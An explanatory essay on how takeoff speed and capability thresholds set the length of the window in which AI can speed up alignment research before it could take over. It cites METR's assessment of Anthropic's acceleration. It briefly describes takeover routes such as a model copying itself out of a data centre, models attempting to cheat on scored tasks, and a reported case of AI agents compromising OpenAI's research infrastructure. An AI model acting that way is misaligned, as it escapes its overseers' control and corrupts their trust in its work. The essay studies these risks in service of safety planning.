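# How takeoff speed determines the length of the alignment research window

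## The two capability thresholds and the time between them

AI alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The term usually includes overseeing and monitoring systems whose goals are uncertain, but not the broader work of making society more resilient to hostile AI. Much of the daily work is like other machine learning engineering. Researchers write and debug code, collect training data, train a model, and measure whether it deceives or flatters users less often than before.

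Leading AI companies plan to hand a growing share of alignment research to AI systems. For this plan to work, AI has to become good enough at research to greatly speed up alignment work some time before it could take control from people against their will. The time between these two points is the alignment research window. Its length depends on takeoff speed, which is roughly how fast AI goes from doing a modest share of research work to far exceeding human ability.

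### Why companies want AI to do alignment research

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress at the evaluation organisation METR, finds that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include using AI for alignment research. She discussed this plan at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that would work, under human supervision, on alignment as well as deep learning. OpenAI adds that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities.

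*AI for AI safety* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explains the worry about pace through two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help more. In the safety loop, people use AI systems that are safe at their present level to do safety work, which lets people use the next level safely too. The first loop advances the capability frontier, which is the most capable AI that a developer has built. The second raises the safety range, which is the highest capability level that the developer can handle safely. If AI labour drives the first loop while alignment research still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow, the frontier will probably outpace the safety range, unless alignment turns out to be easy or developers hold capabilities back for a long time.

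The safety loop can succeed by widening the safety range fast enough or by restraining frontier capabilities. But a developer who freezes capabilities also freezes the quality of the AI labour available for safety work.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), makes a further argument that does not depend on pace. If people could work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, they could also build an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top human experts, since this is no harder. Carlsmith calls this second AI an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". People could then use its much faster help to work out how to build the aligned superintelligence. An alignment MVP may also be within reach even if people could never have solved the full problem alone.

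In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic tried a small version of the idea by setting its model Claude to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and privacy violation. Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model, tested it and tried again. Depending on the failure, its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one. On deception, Claude averaged 85% and six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%, but the comparison favours Claude because the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing a test result. In a second test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not received most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

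The companies' plan would repeat this step, with a weaker model helping to align a stronger one, in each generation. But every task here had a score to improve, and Anthropic's monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the transcripts. Much alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that on these fuzzier tasks, AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even without intending to sabotage the work.

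Using AI to solve alignment may mean relying on early systems that are themselves misaligned, which Cotra grants is a huge obstacle. She does not think the obstacle is greater for alignment research than for other protective work, because an AI that wanted to take over would also have reason to do a bad job on biodefence. She is fairly hopeful about "control" techniques, which aim to get useful work out of AI systems without relying on their good intentions. But she thinks that checking every output would slow the research down, and that people would hand the AI the power to take over if they stopped checking. Part of any window therefore has to be spent on verification.

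### The opening and closing thresholds

Carlsmith calls the favourable range of capability the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI systems in this range can radically improve how humanity handles the alignment problem, if people manage to draw that ability out of them. Any attempt by these systems to disempower humanity would also have at most a negligible chance of success against the countermeasures in place.

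The bottom of the range gives the opening threshold, the capability level at which AI greatly speeds up alignment research. The top gives the closing threshold, the level at which AI could disempower humanity despite the countermeasures in place. The opening threshold here concerns only alignment research, but Carlsmith's bottom of the range also takes into account AI that helps people evaluate risks or agree on limits. He notes that these uses may become available at different capability levels, so AI might be able to help with coordination before it can do alignment research.

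An AI crosses the closing threshold when it becomes capable of taking over, whatever it wants. It might be well disposed, but people would then be relying on it to choose not to take over, and would have no other protection if they were wrong about its motives. Carlsmith calls the region beyond this threshold the "spicy zone". Alignment research can continue there if enough progress on AI motivations has come first.

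The definition of the closing threshold refers to countermeasures, so better countermeasures raise the threshold. For example, a model that can copy itself out of its developer's data centre and break into other computers for processing power could begin a takeover this way in a world with weak cybersecurity. If defenders have already used AI to find and fix the security holes, the same model may have no other computers to run on. Carlsmith's other examples of countermeasures include monitoring for rogue AI activity and cheap, rapid diagnostics against engineered diseases. AI labour can help build all of these, so people can lengthen the window while they are inside it, but they cannot count on doing everything then. Cotra points out that stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to build up, and that AI may still be of little help with them when it becomes good at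 the dangerous things they protect against.

The other way to lengthen the window is to slow down. Carlsmith suggests that if developers and governments are capable of only limited restraint, they would do best to use it between the thresholds. During an earlier pause, researchers would have less useful AI to work with, and during a later one they would be working with systems that could already take over. He also questions the premise that restraint is limited, since early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving people practice at coordinating and leading them to build the necessary institutions. He adds that a promise to race ahead and stop at the last moment deserves suspicion. These are strong objections. AI systems between the thresholds can also drive rapid capabilities progress, so a company that slows down alone stands to lose most during this period.

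There would be no window if the two thresholds coincided, or if AI reached the closing threshold first. A window could also exist but be useless because people cannot get good safety work out of the AI systems they have. Takeoff speed matters in a third case, where the thresholds are some distance apart but AI moves from one to the other too quickly for anyone to use the time between them.

The picture treats capability as a single line, which it is not. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay accepted this simplification for a toy model but objected that safety depends on much besides capability, and that every developer has its own frontier and its own safety range. The second objection matters for the window because even if one company pauses out of caution, a rival's system can still cross the closing threshold.

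### Takeoff speed and the starting date

Takeoff is the transition from AI that does a modest share of research work to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is measured in calendar time. The classic alternative definition, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what human experts can) to superintelligence. Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both terms slippery and prefers to ask how many years' worth of progress in physical technology each calendar year would bring. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used economic output, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists his definition alongside several others.

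Tom Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, how fast AI itself improves, from impact takeoff, how fast its effect on the world grows, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). The two thresholds are capability levels, so capabilities takeoff determines the length of the window. The two kinds of takeoff can happen at very different speeds. On the fast view that Cotra sketches, AI goes from automating AI research to unfathomably superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and people outside the AI companies might see little of it until very late.

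"Slow" takeoff is a misleading phrase. On the slow view in Cotra's post, AI has to automate both the physical and software sides of its own production before the feedback loop starts, yet the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Davidson's 2023 model gave about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The 2024 LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests that a gradual takeoff could even be the faster kind, since AI would be contributing to AI research throughout. One commenter on the post observed that "slow" means more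 than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. Those windows call for very different plans, so it is better to specify a start, an end and the number of months between them.

Takeoff speed is also separate from the date at which takeoff starts, which people in the field discuss as "timelines". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one of the group's members had moved a median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. That change moved the expected start earlier but left open how fast AI would progress afterwards. An example from the LessWrong discussion shows how takeoff could start late and still be fast. Suppose that training superintelligence takes 10³⁴ computing operations and training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³. Both might be decades away, but the second figure is nearly a third of the first, so developers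 might reach superintelligence only a year after transformative AI. In practice, the start date and speed of takeoff are probably correlated to some extent, and Cotra expects that people who forecast a slower takeoff will tend to forecast a later start as well.

The illustration counts only raw computation. Developers also get more out of the same chips through better algorithms, data and training methods, and these gains are called software progress. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so a company that doubles its chips and triples its software efficiency has six times the effective compute. Davidson states his assumptions in effective compute. His median guess in 2023 was that training AGI would take 10³⁶ operations "using 2020 algorithms", and better algorithms would reduce the physical computation required. With a guess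 of 10³¹ instead, he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 40%, three years at about 70%, and ten years at about 90%. Software progress matters especially for short takeoffs because it requires no new factories, and the prospect of AI improving its own software is the main reason some researchers expect takeoff to last only months.

### How long the window has to be

Cotra says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the companies' plan makes sense only if there is a period in which AI transforms safety research but is not yet uncontrollably powerful. People must be able to notice that they are approaching this period, and it must last at least six months or a year even without a drastic slowdown. If AI instead passes some threshold of generality and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, the plan fails, and probably nobody would notice before it was too late.

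Part of the case for a window of months rather than weeks is organisational. Wiblin suggested that a company might spend a short window debating whether to redirect its resources, and decide only after it had closed. Cotra agreed that a plan is hard to carry out if it requires a large corporation to change course abruptly, and would like companies, beforehand, to steadily raise the share of AI labour that goes to safety.

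Her default guess is about twelve months from the automation of AI research to vastly superhuman AI. This only just meets her condition, and she says twelve months to get everything in order is "just not enough time". Given a clear warning, she would vote to stretch this period to ten or twenty years by advancing gradually, rather than stopping for a decade and then jumping ahead.

The twelve-month figure is a judgement, not a model output, and elsewhere in the conversation Cotra mentions anything from six months to six years. The end points also don't exactly match the two thresholds. AI might greatly speed up alignment research some time before it automates AI research as a whole, which would open the window earlier and lengthen it. It might also become able to disempower humanity well before it is vastly superhuman, which would close the window earlier and shorten it. There is no strong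 reason to think that these two effects cancel. The interview dates from October 2025, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra reported that software forecasts she had made in January 2026 already looked much too conservative. That is evidence that the period between the thresholds will start earlier, but weaker evidence about how long it will last.

### Which problems show up before the window opens

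Takeoff speed also affects what researchers know when they reach the opening threshold, as Buck Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022). In a fast takeoff, he wrote, the danger of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many aspects of the problem first appear in weaker systems that cannot cause a catastrophe, and companies work on them for ordinary commercial reasons. Those already worried about takeover then have to predict which parts of the problem industry will not handle by default.

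On this point, events so far have fit a slow takeoff. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The ten failures in Anthropic's experiment are also problems that developers can already observe and measure in systems short of the closing threshold.

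These early warnings give researchers something to practise on, but they may not cover the failures that matter most. Anthropic notes that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark for them exists. If an AI would try to seize power only when it had a real chance of success, people would not see it try before then. A long run of visible, manageable problems could also be followed by a very quick final stretch, if progress stays gradual up to some point and then accelerates sharply.

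## Calculating the window from capability distance and speed

One can calculate the length of the window by dividing the capability between the thresholds into small steps, working out how long AI takes to cross each step, and adding up the times. If progress accelerates sharply near the end, AI crosses the last steps before the closing threshold very quickly, but the window can still last many months because AI crosses the early steps more slowly.

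### The window as an integral

Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), derives a formula for the time AI takes to climb from one capability level to another. With the two thresholds as its limits, the formula gives the length of the window:

$$W = \int_{A_{\text{open}}}^{A_{\text{close}}} \frac{1}{f(A)}\, dA$$

Here $W$ is the length of the window in calendar time, $A$ is AI capability on some numerical scale, and $A_{\text{open}}$ and $A_{\text{close}}$ are the levels of the opening and closing thresholds. The pace, $f(A)$, is how fast capability rises at level $A$, in units per year, so $1/f(A)$ is the number of years AI takes per unit of capability at that level. Multiplying by a tiny step $dA$ gives the time for that step, and the integral adds up these times. A hiker can calculate the time for a route with flat and steep stretches in the same way, by dividing distance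 by speed for each stretch and adding the results.

In the formula, the pace of AI progress depends only on capability. It also depends on how many chips a company can buy and whether a government steps in, so $f(A)$ has to stand for the actual pace AI will have at each capability level, whatever the cause.

A convenient unit for $A$ is the year-equivalent, the AI progress made in one year at the pace before AI sped up AI research. On this scale the old pace is one unit per year, so $f(A)$ is the speed-up multiplier. If the multiplier stays constant, the window is the distance between the thresholds divided by the multiplier.

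The table uses a distance of three year-equivalents, purely for illustration. Its last column gives the extra time if the closing threshold were one year-equivalent higher.

| Pace compared with the old pace | Length of the window | Gain from a closing threshold one year-equivalent higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 36 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 9 months | 3 months |
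| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 2, then 4, then 8 times | 10.5 months | 0.75 months (at 16 times) |

In the accelerating case on the bottom row, the three steps take 6 months, 3 months and 1.5 months, so the first step takes up more than half of the window. Dividing 36 months by the average of 2, 4 and 8, which is about 4.7, would give only 7.7 months. This is too short because AI spends more time at the slow paces than at the fast ones.

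In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) made this kind of calculation for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. For each gap between two milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would need to close it without AI help, then simulated how long it would take with a multiplier that rises along the way. The first gap runs from AI that matches the best human coders to AI that matches the best human AI researchers. They gave a 15% chance that there would be no gap, and otherwise a median of four years of human work. With a multiplier rising from 5 to 25, closing the gap took about 0.3 years in the simulation. The next two gaps were much wider, at 19 and 95 years of human work, but the forecast's median dates left only four or five months for each, because the multiplier climbed to 250 and then to 2,000.

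The distances in that forecast were at least as uncertain as the speeds. The 80% range for the second gap ran from 2.3 to 380 years of human work. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced the forecast. Their distances are not quite year-equivalents, because they hold computing power fixed. The distance between the opening and closing thresholds is even harder to estimate, because it depends on countermeasures that mostly do not exist yet. This uncertainty carries over fully to any estimate of the window's length, because doubling the distance at a given pace doubles the time.

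### Why moving the opening threshold gains more time

Suppose that, in the accelerating case, better countermeasures raise the closing threshold by one year-equivalent. If the pace keeps doubling, AI crosses the extra step at 16 times the old pace, so the window grows by about three weeks. Now suppose researchers instead learn to get the same alignment help from a model one year-equivalent weaker, which lowers the opening threshold by that amount. If AI crosses that extra step at the old pace, the window grows by a year.

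A small shift in either threshold, whether deliberate or the result of a mistake, changes the window by the size of the shift divided by the pace at that threshold. In the accelerating case, an opening threshold half a year-equivalent higher than expected shortens the window by about three months, while an error of the same size at the closing threshold changes it by about three weeks.

Lowering the opening threshold by one year-equivalent may no longer add a full year to the window. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic already makes progress at about twice its historical rate. At that pace, the change adds six months, which is still eight times the gain at the other end of the window.

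These gains are in calendar time, and a month near the opening threshold is probably less useful than a month near the closing threshold, when AI can do better research. Countermeasures also limit the damage from attacks that fall short of a takeover. So the asymmetry is a reason to look for alignment work that weaker models can already do, but it does not show that countermeasures are a poor use of effort.

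If progress runs at a constant speed, lowering the opening threshold adds as much time to the window as raising the closing threshold by the same amount. At a steady four times the old pace, a year-equivalent adds three months either way. If progress slows because research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, raising the closing threshold adds more time than lowering the opening one.

A deliberate slowdown late in the window can also reverse the result. If developers in the accelerating case held AI progress to the old pace during the third step, that step would take 12 months instead of 1.5, and the window would last 21 months. While the limit held, each further year-equivalent of countermeasures would add another year to the window. Countermeasures therefore add much more time with a speed limit than without one.

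In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws that include speed limits on AI improving AI. He suggests, among other measures, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this rule into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Four months would still be a sizeable addition to a 10.5-month window, though some of the delay might fall before the window opens or after it closes.

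Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favours late restraint, but for a different reason. He separates the time until AGI is available from a deliberate pause before its deployment. He argues that small changes to the pause probably matter more than equally small changes to the earlier period, because during the pause researchers would have the actual system to study. His model assumes weeks to months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. Because this schedule is an assumption, the model's results are not evidence that the late months would be so productive.

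### How the growth regime changes the window

So far the multipliers have been arbitrary. Models of AI improving AI usually derive the pace of progress from capability, often with the equation $f(A) = kA^p$. The constant $k$ sets the overall speed, and the exponent $p$ sets how strongly the pace depends on current capability. (Ord calls this exponent $r$, but researchers also use $r$ for the returns to software research, which help determine the exponent.) $A$ now has to be a quantity that can double, such as the efficiency of AI software.

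If $p$ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If $p$ equals 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If $p$ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the growth rate then rises with the quantity itself, so in theory the quantity reaches infinity in finite time, at a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ray Solomonoff discussed this possibility for self-improving AI in 1985, and many later fast-takeoff scenarios are based on it.

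Ord shows that this list omits a regime. With $f(A) = A \log A$, capability eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. Growth has a singularity exactly when the integral from the starting level to infinity, which gives the total time, is finite. Extending the integral to infinity corresponds to raising the window's closing threshold without limit, so if the total is finite, the window has a maximum length that no improvement in countermeasures can exceed.

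The next table compares the regimes for thresholds three doublings apart, with a first doubling that always takes six months.

| Growth regime | Months for each doubling | Window | Gain from one more doubling | Maximum window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing ($p = ½$) | 6, 8.5, 12 | 26.5 months | 17 months | None |
| Exponential ($p = 1$) | 6, 6, 6 | 18 months | 6 months | None |
| Faster than exponential, no singularity | 6, 3, 2 | 11 months | 1.5 months | None |
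| Singularity ($p = 2$) | 6, 3, 1.5 | 10.5 months | 0.75 months | 12 months |

The bottom row is the accelerating case again, measured in doublings instead of year-equivalents. In the row above it, each doubling takes six months divided by its number in the sequence, which produces growth like Ord's $A \log A$. These two windows differ by only two weeks, but the difference becomes important if the thresholds are much further apart. Ten doublings would take 17.6 months without the singularity and just under 12 months with it. For thresholds a few doublings apart, whether growth is slowing, steady or accelerating matters far more than whether it reaches a singularity.

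It would also be hard to tell the last two regimes apart in time. Ord points out that a singularity depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a limited stretch can't establish one or rule one out. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, it would never reach a singularity even if that pattern continued indefinitely, though many people would take it for hyperbolic growth.

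Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. A model with a singularity can still describe a long stretch of real progress before it breaks down. In the course he finds plausible, capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over more of the work, and settles into a much faster exponential when the generation time (the time for one trip round the feedback loop) cannot fall much further. Finally, capability levels off at some ceiling.

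On such a path, the window depends on where the thresholds fall. If both lie in the fast exponential stretch, the window is short and the pace within it is steady, so moving either threshold by the same amount gains the same small amount of time. The difference between moving one and moving the other is greatest when the opening threshold lies in the slow stretch and the closing threshold in the fast one, because the same shift then gains far more time at the opening. If capability levels off below the closing threshold, the window stays open until something raises that limit. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), some simulations go from full automation of AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and AI needs more computing power to reach superintelligence. The fast runs usually require each doubling of capability to take less time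 than the last.

The window can be short even if progress doesn't accelerate within it. Ord observes that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year. At that pace, three year-equivalents of progress take 3.6 months, as shown in the first table.

### Why a single capability scale is a simplification

Whether growth in capability is called linear or exponential depends on how it is measured. Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Changing the scale can make the capability thresholds look closer together or further apart, but it does not change the length of the window, because it rescales the pace of progress along with the thresholds.

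A more serious difficulty is that the thresholds depend on different skills. AI needs research ability to reach the opening threshold, while hacking or weapons design may matter more for the closing one. If these skills improve at different rates, no single integral gives the window. Its length is the date AI reaches the closing threshold minus the date it reaches the opening one, which can be negative. For example, if AI is 12 months from greatly speeding up alignment research and 18 months from being able to take over, the window will last six months. If the skills needed for a takeover instead improve twice as fast, AI will have them in nine months, three months before it can greatly speed up alignment research.

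One reason to expect uneven progress is that much recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Ord suggests that performance may level off on tasks without such answers. Even unlimited efficiency at checkable tasks would not guarantee human-level ability at the rest. Breaking into a computer system is a checkable task, but much of alignment research is not.

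The thresholds are also gradual. Carlsmith notes that AI becomes useful for safety work by degrees. Beyond the closing threshold, the danger increases gradually as AI systems gain more routes to a takeover and fewer copies need to cooperate in one.

Measured trends can mislead for a related reason. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human. Ord points out that it would go to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, even if AI still learned more slowly than people or lacked their creativity. The time horizon could therefore rise sharply while AI remained well short of either threshold.

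## How much AI already speeds up AI research

By the best outside estimate, AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as it was before, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. People still lead most of the work there. The company has not reached full automation of AI research, where AI could replace every human researcher, so the speed-up comes from AI doing some tasks and helping with others. The tasks that people still do limit how large the speed-up can be.

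### How the remaining human work limits the speed-up

Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that each take one day. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project still takes the day that a researcher needs for the tenth, so it goes ten times as fast. Making the AI even quicker gains nothing more. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out a similar limit for programs that can run only partly in parallel. If AI takes over a share $a$ of the working time and does that share $s$ times as fast as a person, the speed-up of the whole project is

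$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

When $s$ is very large, the speedup approaches $1/(1-a)$, which is 2 times if AI takes over half the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Most of the gain therefore comes late, since going from 90% to 95% doubles the pace, as much as automating the entire first half of the work.

Checking the AI's work lowers these figures. If a researcher needs a tenth of a day to check each of the nine automated tasks, the project takes 1.9 days, and the speed-up falls from 10 times to about 5.

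The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but they tend to do more of whatever has become easier. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts an Anthropic researcher telling METR that staff used to skip some experiments that needed a day or two of coding, and now test many more ideas with AI's help. These extra experiments have some value, so the true gain can exceed the formula's estimate, but they are probably worth less on average than the ones people already thought worth two days of work. In a LessWrong discussion of a note by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter reported being able to test more product ideas than before, but finding good ones about as often.

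### Faster coding, faster researchers and faster AI progress

Claims that AI speeds up research can refer to how fast people write code, how much research they get done, or how fast AI improves. The speed-up usually shrinks in that order. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so researchers speed up less than their coding does. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster does not give them more chips, so software progress speeds up less than the researchers do. Growth in effective compute speeds up even less, because it also depends on physical computing power, which for now grows at much the same rate whether or not AI helps the researchers.

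The table shows how much this matters under the simple assumptions that coding takes up half of a researcher's time, that research labour and computing power for experiments are equally important to software progress, and that software supplies half of all AI progress.

| | If coding becomes 10 times as fast and nothing else changes | If AI progress is to double |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of researchers | 1.8 times | 9 times |
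| Speed-up of software progress | 1.35 times | 3 times |
| Speed-up of AI progress overall | 1.17 times | 2 times |

In the middle column, a tenfold gain in coding speed makes AI progress 17% faster. The right-hand column works back from a doubling of AI progress to the research speedup it would require. If physical computing power supplies half of progress and keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If labour and computing power are equally important to software progress, it rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work nine times as fast. Faster coding alone could not achieve this, because even instant coding would only double a researcher's pace. AI would also have to speed up most of the rest of the job, such as planning experiments and interpreting their results.

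The backward calculation is a version of one by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that doubling overall progress requires software progress to be two to three times as fast and researchers to work roughly four to nine times as fast. She adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring used to make up for this, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at double the old pace. She therefore estimates that researchers need a speed-up of around ten times today, though she calls the figure very uncertain. By this she means that each researcher would get ten working days for every calendar day, which is worth much more than a tenfold increase in staff.

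In July 2026 Kwa guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, well below the estimate of 10 times. The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about how much labour matters compared with computing power, which nobody has measured well.

Direct evidence on researchers' productivity is not much better. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate. But staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier claim of large gains. It guessed that AI was speeding up the company's researchers by about 1.55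 times, and by about 1.75 times for research engineering alone. If that guess and Cotra's estimate are both right, the speed-up rose more than sixfold in about half a year, but it is more likely that at least one of them is well off.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Counting code can also mislead. AI may write longer code for the same job, and Kwa points out that people may use it for low-stakes code that they would never have written by hand, which is worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as their normal work. Controlled experiments have problems too, because developers avoid submitting tasks that they would hate to do without AI. It is therefore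 better to measure the progress of the models themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked with Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try out the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

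The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since weak models fail nearly all of its tasks and strong ones pass nearly all of them. The index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score for each model, so models released years apart can be compared. METR fitted one trend to Anthropic's scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to later scores.

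The later trend was about 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the previous section's terms, Anthropic made about 1.9 year-equivalents of progress in one year. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices in the analysis make a larger difference. Under different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. These assumptions matter so much because they determine how far apart the index places the models. If it stretches out differences between strong models, progress at the top looks faster than it is.

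The trend also depends on which models are included. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored almost six points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models, which was rising by about 14 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that came out later, was only about one point above the line. From public models alone, one could therefore argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the unreleased models make this reading much harder to defend because they continue the steeper climb.

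When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the gap. The index may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure is misleading. Anthropic also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, so the increase would look larger than it was.

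Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. They said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. If this means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

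AI was helping people do research much more than it was doing research alone. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described early signs that this might come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is probably the assessment's most important finding for the length of the alignment research window, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

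Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers accelerate. Even the redacted evidence was not decisive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

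The benchmark analysis alone is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Narrowing this down to "about twice" requires trusting METR's judgement of evidence it could not publish. There are reasons to trust it, since METR had no financial stake in the answer and published its doubts in some detail. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

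### When Anthropic said its progress had doubled

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

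The private version of the report was closer to the threshold, with a central estimate of acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

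On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

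Nearly three months passed between the August report and the November filing. In the previous section's example, where the pace rises from 2 to 4 to 8 times the old one, the whole window lasted 10.5 months. A similar delay in recognising that AI had reached the opening threshold would use up more than a quarter of that window. People outside a company learn of changes even later, because staff can use a new model to help build its successor before the public knows the new model exists.

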